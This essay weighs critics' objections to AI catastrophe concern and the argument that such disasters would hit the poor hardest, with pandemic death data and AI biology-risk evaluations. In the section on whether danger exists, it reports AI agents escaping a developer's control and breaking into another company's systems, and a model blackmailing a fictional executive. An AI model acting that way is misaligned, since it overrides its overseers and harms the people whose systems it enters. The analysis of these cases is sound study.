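# Arguments that an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the poor and marginalized

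## What the critics charge and what the defenders reply

An AI catastrophe is a very large disaster caused by AI systems or people using them, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by machines that nobody can switch off. Until 2023, the idea mostly interested a small community of researchers and philosophers. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May, executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

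Researchers who study AI's current effects on people objected to the letter. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes their complaint that it dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over harms the industry was already causing. Many of these critics write as feminists or opponents of colonialism, and they also ask who is worried about the speculative dangers.

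In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to video of a thief. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna tell his story at the start of *The AI Con* (2025). Existing software caused this harm, and a legislature could act on it now. The critics object that people who will never be jailed because of such software ask the public to fear a machine that nobody has built.

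Defenders can accept what the critics say about Detroit. They reply that disasters tend to kill the poor first, so anyone who cares about people with little power has more reason than most to prevent an AI catastrophe, which would be the largest disaster.

### The terms

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, though some authors use the term only for extinction. *Catastrophic risk* means a risk of death or damage on a very large scale that most of humanity could survive. The difference matters for arguments about the poor because they could be less likely than others to survive a catastrophe, whereas extinction would leave no survivors and could be unequal only in who dies first and how. *Present harms* are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, labour exploitation and wrongful denial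 of services.

Häggström (2024) distinguishes two research fields in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. *AI safety* deals mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control of the world, while *AI ethics* deals with the effects of today's systems, such as bias, deepfakes, lost privacy and carbon emissions. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says openly that his heart lies with safety. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing endangers nobody's safety.

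Feminist critics of technology examine how gender, together with race and class, decides whose experience counts as knowledge and who gets to define the problem. The decolonial critique overlaps heavily with the feminist one but starts from *coloniality*, which Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe as patterns of power between colonizer and colonized that outlast formal independence and still shape work, culture and knowledge. They compare technology corporations to the metropoles of old empires, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They also list "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of their own approach, a warning that applies equally to defenders who invoke the poor.

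Critics make four charges, which mix complaints about *fact* (what is happening or will happen), *priority* (what people should deal with first), *motive* (why people say what they say) and *authority* (who gets to define the danger and decide what to do about it). A reply can be true and still not answer the charge if it settles a question of fact when the critic raised one of authority.

| Charge | What critics claim | What it concerns | The defenders' reply |
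|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege charge | Those who fear extinction are those whom present harms spare | Motive, priority | *Unequal-burden argument*: a catastrophe would harm poor and marginalized people first or most, so preventing it serves them |
| Humanity charge | Talk of "humanity" hides people whose worlds have already ended | Authority, priority | *Universalist reply*: concern about extinction is impartial, because extinction would kill everyone |
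| Origins charge | The worry comes from tainted intellectual traditions | Motive, authority | *Origins reply*: who first voiced a worry, and why, does not show whether it is true |
| Distraction argument | Talk of catastrophe takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms | Fact, priority, sometimes motive | *No-rivalry reply*: the two kinds of work do not compete, or even help each other |

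### The privilege charge

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a June 2016 New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars while developers were building sexism and racism into the software that sorts people. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) belonged to "affluent white men". A machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat to them, she wrote, but for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

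The "perhaps" is Crawford's own, and it suits a conjecture about motive. Later critics relied less on such conjecture. Myers West and Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, argued in The Atlantic in 2023 that the debate is far removed from how people use AI. They wrote that algorithms have wrongly deprived some people of health coverage and kept others in custody. Meredith Whittaker, who founded AI Now with Crawford and now runs the messaging service Signal, focused the charge on priorities. In an interview that Belshaw excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that everyone else's injuries do not matter until then.

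Defenders answer with the unequal-burden argument, and some critics accept its factual premise. Mohamed and colleagues discuss the Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of guidelines concerned with autonomous weapons and the safety of very capable AI. They call both subjects critical, but fault the drafters for not recognising that conflict zones in developing countries feel such security risks first. Bristow and colleagues quote another critic who makes very nearly the unequal-burden argument, though as an accusation, by saying that elites are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else on the planet does first.

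Still, this argument does not answer the charge about motive. A rich man may want to prevent extinction for selfish reasons, even if the poor would benefit most whatever his motive. To answer Crawford, defenders need evidence about who actually worries about extinction, including people outside rich countries and outside the industry. To answer Whittaker, they have to show that marginalized people would gain enough from prevention, by their own reckoning, to justify effort that could have gone to the harms they already suffer.

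The group of people who worry about AI catastrophe has changed somewhat since 2016. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist with a long record on labour rights, hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. Bender and Hanna mocked it in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). Hanna noted that all the speakers were men and, as far as she could tell, from the majority ethnic groups of their countries. But two of the four panellists were Chinese, so Crawford's description of who worries needs at least some revision, though the complaint about gender still holds.

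### The humanity charge

The journalist Karen Hao, who has covered OpenAI since 2019, made this charge in 2025 through the story of Mophat Okinyi, which she tells in her book *Empire of AI*. Okinyi worked in Kenya for Sama, a contractor that OpenAI hired to help build a filter for its models' output. His team sorted violent and sexual text, much of it about abuse, for around $2 an hour, and his own quota was 15,000 items a month. The work devastated him, and his wife left with his stepdaughter. Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that OpenAI had responded to her earlier newspaper report by saying such work was necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity. She asked whom the company defines as having humanity. Indigenous writers go further and describe worlds that colonization has already ended.

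The universalist reply, that extinction would kill Okinyi too, is almost a truism, but it doesn't answer Hao's question about who counts when a company weighs the harm done in serving everyone. Those who set the agenda on catastrophic risk could answer it only through their conduct. They would need to treat the destruction of a particular community as the kind of loss they exist to prevent, and give people like Okinyi a say in which risks anyone takes on humanity's behalf.

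Hao restated the charge as a theory of empire. She told The Intercept (2026) that AI companies resemble empires in four ways: they take resources that belong to others, underpay labour, control what researchers can find out, and tell a story in which a good empire must win because an evil one would bring ruin. On her account, the claim that AI could kill us all is part of that story and helps the companies justify their own empires.

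This charge is hard to dismiss when it is made against a company that warns of disaster and keeps building. It has much less force against people who signed a letter asking every laboratory to stop. Hao told Democracy Now!, in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, that "doomers", like the optimists they quarrel with, conclude that they must control the technology themselves. She was describing factions inside OpenAI and may well be right about them, but her remark does not fit campaigners who want nobody to have the technology.

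Hao has had to make one large correction to her evidence on present harms, though it does not affect Okinyi's testimony. Andy Masley, who directs the group Effective Altruism DC, questioned her claim that a proposed Google data centre in Chile would use more than a thousand times as much water as the local community. Hao traced the figure to a mistaken unit in a government document and withdrew it, but the centre could still use more water than the town's population.

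### The origins charge

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this charge most fully in 2024, using the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they trace back to eugenics. Hao argued more narrowly to The Intercept that people have long tried to measure intelligence to prove some races superior, that scientists still have no agreed definition of it, and that the concept of "superintelligence" therefore has no foundation.

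The defenders are right that a belief with ugly origins can be true, but critics can accept this and still argue that the origins matter. Nobody can yet test a forecast of extinction, so the public has to rely partly on the forecasters' judgement, and the history of a school of thought is evidence about its judgement. Listeners can hardly avoid asking who the experts are when their estimates differ as widely as they did at a United States Senate forum in late 2023. Bender and Hanna describe how Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity, and the answers ran from 0 to 90 per cent.

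An argument whose steps an outsider can check without trusting anybody would answer the charge, and Häggström offers a candidate. His first premise is that it is possible, in the not-too-distant future, to build a machine vastly better than humans at the cognitive tasks that matter for taking over the world. His second is that such a machine may pursue goals very different from human values unless its makers align it closely with them. From these he infers a risk of conflict that humanity could lose. One can reject either premise, but Hao's objection to the concept of intelligence largely doesn't apply to his argument, because he refers only to capabilities relevant to taking over and so needs no general scale of intelligence.

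Defenders who say "look at the argument, not the person" cannot then cite a Nobel prize in support of a worry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from autumn 2026, complains that interviewers assume the people who build AI must know best, while critics go into the "sceptics box". These defenders ought to agree with that complaint, because it too objects to judging an argument by who makes it.

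### The distraction argument

Crawford made this argument too, in October 2016, with the lawyer Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hanna and Bender made the same claim in the title of *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, and in *The AI Con* they added a claim about intent, calling the language of p(doom) a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies and blind to daily injuries. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that companies that talk up the danger are saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering* (2026) reports.

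Häggström uses a simple model to reply that AI safety and AI ethics need not be rivals. If the wider field that contains both has a fixed pool of attention and money, every gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. But if growth in AI safety makes people take the whole field more seriously, the pool grows, and enough may spill over to leave AI ethics better off. The model doesn't settle which case holds, so Häggström treats the question as empirical and cites preliminary studies that tend to support the second.

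Measurements of coverage, funding and legislation could therefore settle only the factual version of the distraction charge. They could not show whether a company intended to distract people, because it may have tried and failed. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, make an argument about priority that would hold even if funding to address AI's other risks were growing. They accept that progress in AI may have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but deny that this makes it a global priority, because other risks from AI are as important and far more urgent, and because a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage sooner. They also suspect that the regulations industry leaders propose would entrench those leaders' power.

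### Whether there is a danger at all

A disagreement about fact underlies the four charges. Bristow and colleagues call it arguably one of the root differences between the camps. People in AI safety, they write, generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in AI ethics give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. The unequal-burden argument and the universalist reply both assume that the hazard is real, since without a hazard there is no burden to share out. Bender and Hanna reject that assumption. On the podcast, Bender said she thought superintelligence would never arrive, and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, called the threat "made up".

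They recorded that episode in May 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts how about 1,200 agents coordinated through message boards they had built. The Nation is a magazine of the American left, and its headline marks a shift in who is alarmed. On the podcast, Bender had dismissed an earlier report of a model blackmailing an executive as interactive fiction. That was fair, because the executive did not exist, but Hugging Face is a real company. The break-in was very far from extinction, and nobody should infer a probability of extinction from it. But *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, has now happened briefly and on a small scale, so critics can no longer base their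 case on its being imaginary.

Lazar and colleagues supposed in 2023 that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. They said that if the signatories believed otherwise, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. Prospect reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about his former colleagues, the argument from urgency is weaker than it was, but there is much more reason to ask why anyone should trust those companies with the decision.

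## What it means for a catastrophe to fall hardest on the poor

The unequal-burden argument, which defenders offer against the privilege charge, has several steps, and a critic could accept some of them and reject others:

1. AI makes certain disasters, such as pandemics and wars, more likely or more destructive.
2. These disasters reach poor and marginalized people more often than others, or hurt them more when they do.
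3. Poor and marginalized people therefore bear more of the expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability).
4. Preventing an AI catastrophe would spare them that harm without costing them more than it saved.
5. Preventing it therefore serves them.

Risk analysts usually multiply the first two steps together. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security that the Future of Life Institute helped fund, defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation thinks AI could raise all three by making attackers more capable, adding opaque software whose faults can go unnoticed, and leaving less time to respond.

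Because the factors multiply, AI could harm the poor more without singling them out. Suppose an epidemic kills four times as large a share of the poor as of the rich. If AI doubles the chance of an epidemic, it doubles the risk for both groups, but the increase is four times as large for a poor person.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the Federation barely addresses. Its section on the distribution of harm mentions civilians and countries that invest less in AI, but not poverty. African researchers have examined the question in much more depth.

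### The case from the Global South

Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) called the concern that AI could pursue goals at odds with human values "well-grounded", and asked what part Global South countries could play in governing AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case so far that the damage would be unequal. They defined "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and expected such systems within five to ten years.

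One paper lists five vulnerabilities that many Global South countries share: weak state institutions, economies that depend on exporting the products of cheap labour, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that already hold a subordinate place in the world. It then describes six ways AI could cause harm, most of which involve one or more of these vulnerabilities.

AI could harm poor countries economically by reducing demand for their cheap labour. If software can handle telemarketing and IT support, companies in rich countries have less reason to send that work abroad, and capable robots could later have the same effect on factory work. The gains would go mainly to the countries that build the models.

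Armed conflict is the second route. Some analysts doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get advanced AI weapons, because they lack the expertise and computing power. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers already send drones to the factions they favour, that groups could also smuggle weapons or adapt commercial products, and that prices tend to fall.

Their third route is repression. A ruler could set software agents to watch dissidents indefinitely, and if he could control machines, he could use them in place of soldiers, who are more likely to refuse an order out of conscience. Courts and regulators in many of these countries are too weak to stop him. They also point out that about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980, and call it "infinitely likely" that such a past emboldens later rulers. That claim is far too strong, and it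 is hard to reconcile with the wave of democratization since the 1970s that they also describe.

The evidence is thinner for the fourth route, manipulation. They cite a survey that found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries, though their own definition of the Global South excludes China. They also point to lower levels of schooling, but the study they cite links education to belief in scientific misinformation, and they say only that the same could largely hold for manipulation. The fifth route is cultural. Models learn from mostly Western text and from human raters' judgements, so governments and businesses that come to depend on these models would absorb Western norms as well.

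The sixth route is mass death, possibly extinction, caused by *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from the ones people intended it to have. Here Abungu and colleagues change their argument, calling such deaths "particularly unjust" because the technology would have come from rich countries and mainly benefited them. They do not claim that misaligned AI would kill a larger share of people in the Global South. They add that extinction would go against the concern for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic communities.

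People who gained nothing from a gamble and had no say in it have more to complain about when it goes wrong than people who gained from it. This complaint is about fairness, and it would apply even if every country lost the same share of its people. It is closer to what Karen Hao says about empires than to the unequal-burden argument.

Of the six routes, only war and mass death lead directly to killing on a very large scale. The other four are mostly worse versions of harms that already exist. They give Global South governments good reason to care about advanced AI, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI *catastrophe* would be unequal.

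Tombe and Kilungu's *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, also argues that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms, and stresses how little influence the continent has over the technology. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, examine which dangers in Africa companies could miss when they test their models for dangerous abilities before release, mostly with Western conditions in mind.

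Anthropic and OpenAI both set the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold of thousands of people but count grave injuries as well as deaths, and they replace the fixed sum of money with 5 per cent of a country's GDP. They point out that $200 billion in damage would be about 6 per cent of annual GDP in the United Kingdom and about 150 per cent in Kenya. Based on financial damage alone, a disaster could therefore cost Kenya a full year's GDP and still not qualify as severe by the companies' measure. Under the new threshold, roughly $40 million in damage would qualify in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy.

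This corrects for inequality between countries but not within them. Poor people own so little that they could lose much of it before total national losses reached 5 per cent.

Ireri and colleagues then split the path to harm into three parts. The *hazard* is the source of danger, the *vulnerability* is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the *exposure* is the surface where the two meet. In their example, the World Health Organization led a campaign from 1955 to eradicate malaria by spraying, with much the same plan everywhere. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa, where large areas had malaria but lacked the public health systems to treat existing cases. The hazard was the same, but the vulnerability and exposure differed. Ireri and colleagues see a similar weakness today, with only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa having reliable electricity.

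They add two conditions. *Amplification* requires that the harm would not have happened without advanced AI. *Suddenness* requires that it arrive too fast for ordinary ways of coping, so a thousand deaths spread over a decade would not count. These conditions suit the unequal-burden argument, because preventing an AI catastrophe would not save anyone from an epidemic that would have happened anyway. The conditions would also exclude much of what Abungu worried about in 2024. Losing export industries could easily cost a country 5 per cent of its GDP, but probably over many years, and the subordination of a culture cannot be measured in deaths or GDP.

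Ireri and colleagues also give an example that bears on the fourth step. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Ireri and colleagues worry about tools that nobody has tested in such places. But if the tools work, a general halt to AI development could deprive those clinics' patients of a benefit, and a defender who claims to act for them has to count that loss.

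### Five meanings of "hardest"

People who say that a catastrophe would hit the poor hardest could mean at least five different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The claim could be about the *number of deaths*. This version is the easiest to make and the least interesting, because most people in the world are not rich, so a disaster that killed at random would still kill far more poor people than rich ones.

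The *death rate*, the share of each group that dies, is a better measure because it does not depend on how many poor people there are. Records of past pandemics and wars are most directly relevant to this meaning of "falling hardest".

A third meaning is *welfare lost per unit of damage*. GFDRR's *Unbreakable*, a 2017 study of natural disasters from a body within the World Bank, has a formula for it:

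risk to well-being = (hazard × exposure × asset vulnerability) ÷ socioeconomic resilience

Hazard here is the probability of the event, exposure is the people and property in the affected area, and asset vulnerability is the value lost when the event strikes that property. Together they give the expected loss of assets in money. *Socioeconomic resilience* is the ratio of asset losses to well-being losses. A well-being loss of $1 million is as bad as a $1 million fall in national consumption that everybody shares equally. Resilience is 81 per cent in Denmark and 25 per cent in Guatemala, so a dollar of damage in Guatemala is as bad as a $4 fall in the country's consumption.

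Within countries the contrast is larger. GFDRR estimates that the poorest fifth of people suffer 11 per cent of the world's asset losses from natural disasters but 47 per cent of the well-being losses. Those shares imply that a dollar of damage reduces well-being about seven times as much for the poorest fifth as for everyone else. Counting well-being also changes which projects look worthwhile. If every country reduced the share of its people exposed to natural hazards by 5 per cent by protecting only the poorest fifth, the world would avoid $7 billion a year in asset losses and $40 billion in well-being losses. Protecting only the other four-fifths instead would avoid $19 billion in asset losses and $22 billion in well-being losses.

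Part of this gap comes from the value judgement that losing a dollar matters more to a poor person. Few people would dispute that, though how much more is open to argument. A larger problem with applying the figures to AI is that GFDRR leaves out death, injury and psychological harm, and its estimates cover floods, storms, earthquakes and tsunamis. The formula is useful for estimating the harm to survivors who have lost homes and wages, but not for predicting who would die. *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Middelanis, Jafino et al., 2025) gives newer estimates of well-being losses for 132 countries, and finds that measures aimed at people on low incomes usually avoid more of those losses per dollar.

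Being *hit first* can mean two things. A single disaster may reach the poor before it reaches others, as a flood first reaches the houses on the lowest ground. Or early, smaller versions of a danger may affect people with little power before the rest of the world has to deal with it. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that Israel used drone swarms in Gaza in 2021, which would be an example of the second. Being hit first in either sense does not imply that the poor end up worse off than others. People hit later may be hit harder, or they may escape because they learned from what happened earlier.

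Finally, the poor may be *slowest to recover*. GFDRR reports that after Ethiopia's famine of 1984–85, most households with few assets took a decade to rebuild their herds. Children who were under three at the famine's height were less likely to finish primary school. When floods and landslides struck Nepal in 2011, only 6 per cent of the very poor sought government support, against almost 90 per cent of the well-off. In a later report on a group of small island states, GFDRR estimated that stronger, faster and more inclusive recovery would cut well-being losses from disasters by 59 per cent on average. Much of the harm therefore comes after the event. Ireri and colleagues expect that after their imagined $200 billion loss, the United Kingdom could borrow and recover fairly soon, while Kenya would probably need an international bailout lasting decades.

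### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled pandemic that would not otherwise happen, and that it would kill 0.5 per cent of rich people and 2 per cent of poor people. Multiplying the chance of the pandemic by each death rate gives expected annual deaths of 5 per 100,000 rich people and 20 per 100,000 poor people, so a poor person's risk is four times a rich person's.

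The total is 50,000 expected deaths among the rich and 1.4 million among the poor, or 28 times as many. Most of that difference comes from population size, since seven times as many poor people as rich people would die even if the death rates were equal.

Now add a yearly chance that AI kills everyone. This adds the same amount to both groups' risk. (The sums below ignore the tiny chance that both disasters happen in one year.)

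| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths per 100,000 rich people | Expected deaths per 100,000 poor people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 120 | 15 | about 1.14 |

The difference between the death rates of poor and rich stays the same, because all of it comes from the pandemic, but the ratio falls towards 1 as extinction makes up more of the total risk. A defender who thinks AI could cause pandemics but is very unlikely to kill everyone can therefore say that the risk falls mainly on the poor, but one who thinks extinction is the main danger cannot, at least if "hardest" refers to death rates.

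The table also gives some support to Kate Crawford's conjecture about why affluent men worry about superintelligence. In the middle row, extinction makes up two-thirds of a rich person's expected risk but only one-third of a poor person's. People who are fairly safe from other dangers have more reason to focus on the one that wealth can't protect them from, though this doesn't make them wrong about its size.

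The poor can still have much to gain from preventing extinction. In the bottom row, removing that danger would spare 100 poor people in every 100,000 each year, five times as many as preventing the pandemic would, and rich people would gain just as much. So prevention can help the poor even when the burden is equal, and a defender could reach the fifth step of the argument without the third. The third step adds a reason for people who give priority to the worst off to care about survivable catastrophes in particular.

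Death rates among rich and poor also have less room to differ as a single disaster gets deadlier. If a pandemic killed half of the rich, the death rate among the poor could be at most twice as high, since it cannot pass 100 per cent. But similar death rates can hide a large inequality in the chance of survival. Suppose a disaster killed 90 per cent of the rich and 99 per cent of the poor. The death rate among the poor would be only 1.1 times as high, yet a rich person would have been ten times as likely to live, and the rich, once an eighth of humanity, would outnumber the poor by 100 million to 70 million. A defender of the argument should therefore consider who would survive when a disaster comes close to extinction.

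Some people who fear AI reject the unequal-burden argument altogether. One participant in an online discussion objected that no argument about the risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) claims that it affects the underprivileged most. In this view, a machine takeover endangers everybody, and nobody describes a misaligned AI that would hurt only the poor. Ireri and colleagues largely agree about the mechanism, since they find nothing distinctively African about how AI becomes misaligned. The objection is wrong only if it is meant to cover every AI catastrophe. An engineered pandemic could leave most of humanity alive, and an AI system that escaped human control could do great damage without killing everyone. In both cases, unequal vulnerability would matter regardless of the AI's goals.

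The objection is correct about extinction itself, so the unequal-burden argument applies only to catastrophes that people survive or to the path to extinction. The path matters more the longer it takes. If a takeover killed everyone within a week, a poor person who died first would lose a few days, but if it took thirty years, a poor child who died at the start would lose three decades that a rich child might live to see.

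## Who dies in pandemics

The unequal-burden argument should be strongest for an engineered pandemic, one that someone starts with a pathogen they built or altered, because most of humanity would probably survive it and earlier pandemics left records of who died. Its defenders still have to show that AI makes such a pandemic more likely or more deadly, and that pandemics kill poor people at higher rates. The records of past deaths are patchy but far better than the evidence about AI.

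### Does AI make an engineered pandemic more likely?

The largest laboratory test so far found no clear effect of AI access on novices' performance. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work alone for up to eight weeks on five tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

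Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is weak reassurance because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. After seeing the results, the researchers made a pooled estimate that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a moderate hindrance or a considerable help.

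The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would first have to set up. The models they used dated from mid-2025. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice held participants back as much as their lack of laboratory skill did, better models could help novices more than these did.

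AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat a high score on a biology test as a measure of danger.

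Developers have to judge how dangerous a model is before they release it, and they set their own thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that they had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June card for *Claude Fable 5*, it had already called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than before. It also wrote there that the underlying model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

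Anthropic decided in November that its next models had not reached CB-2 either. In his blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed it. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold earlier in the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be, but the new test sounds harder to meet. Critics who object to companies defining the danger can fairly cite this change.

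OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates its two November models High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, the top level. SecureBio tested Astra, the more capable of the two, before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored far above the median human expert on tests of biological knowledge, but that its abilities were not a "distinct step change" from those of earlier models.

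These companies' safeguards matter as much as the models' abilities. Anthropic puts strong biology filters on the version it offers to everyone and makes organizations apply for the other, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also watches for misuse, and in September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That doesn't prove that any of them wanted a weapon, but we can learn little about trained scientists from a trial of novices. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

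AI probably raises the chance of an engineered pandemic, more through people who already have some training than through complete beginners, but nobody can responsibly put a number on the increase. The argument holds even if the increase is small. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise for senior leaders about an extremist group that uses AI to engineer a virus. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes the scenario, in which more than 850 million people fall ill and 60 million die. These figures are fictional and aren't evidence of how likely such an attack is. But if AI added even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that size, the expected toll would be 60,000 deaths a year.

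### Influenza in 1918

The best evidence that a pandemic can kill poor people at much higher rates than rich people comes from the influenza of 1918–20. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) collected death records from places that kept good ones. They calculated how many more people died than in normal years and compared this excess with income per head and with latitude, in case climate affected death rates. They then used the relationship to estimate how many people a similar virus would have killed in 2004.

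CIDRAP News' *Study* (2006) describes records from 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces. Wisconsin lost 0.25 per cent of its people, while India's Central Provinces and Berar lost 7.8 per cent, about 31 times as large a share. Income explained about half of the variation in death rates, and latitude made no significant difference. A 10 per cent rise in income went with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in deaths, so doubling a place's income would roughly halve its death rate. Murray and colleagues think most of this effect must have come from nutrition, other illnesses, conditions in poor communities and basic nursing care.

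They estimated that the same pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people (range 51 to 81 million), 96 per cent of them in developing countries. Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would each have had about 30 per cent of the deaths.

The 96 per cent partly reflects population, since developing countries had about 85 per cent of the world's people in 2004. But their death rate would still have been about four times that of rich countries.

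The size of that difference depends on how well rich countries would cope. Murray and colleagues' central estimate for the United States was 297,000 deaths, about 0.1 per cent of the population, whereas the American health department expected 1.9 million, about 0.65 per cent. Murray and colleagues' prediction for developing countries works out at about 1.1 per cent. Someone there would be about eleven times as likely to die as an American on their estimates, but less than twice as likely if the health department was right about America.

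Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, thought Murray and colleagues were too optimistic about rich countries. He told CIDRAP News, which his centre publishes, that hospitals in those countries had almost no spare capacity and that factories abroad made about 80 per cent of pharmaceutical products. He added that subsistence farmers might cope better than city people with a food shortage. He may well be right, but poor countries import medicines too, and rich ones can outbid them when supplies run short. Neil Ferguson, of Imperial College London, also doubted that deaths in rich countries would fall to a third of their 1918 level. But he was unsure about poor countries too, because nobody knew what pandemic influenza would do to the 35 million people then living with HIV.

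Murray and colleagues had to infer death rates from the 1918 pandemic for most of Africa and much of Asia from places with better records, and even registers that look complete can miss many deaths. Estimates from Japan's registers put its losses at under 0.9 per cent of the population. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts instead and found a loss of more than 3.6 per cent, similar to losses in the rest of Asia. If registers missed more deaths in poorer places than in richer ones, as seems likely, the true gap in death rates between them was wider than the one Murray and colleagues measured.

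Death rates in the 1918 pandemic also varied within one rich country, the United States. Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell (2011), in *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States*, found that cities with the highest pneumonia death rates before the pandemic tended to have the highest rates during it. They compared cities, not social classes, so their result doesn't show that poor Americans died at higher rates.

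### COVID-19 and the effect of age

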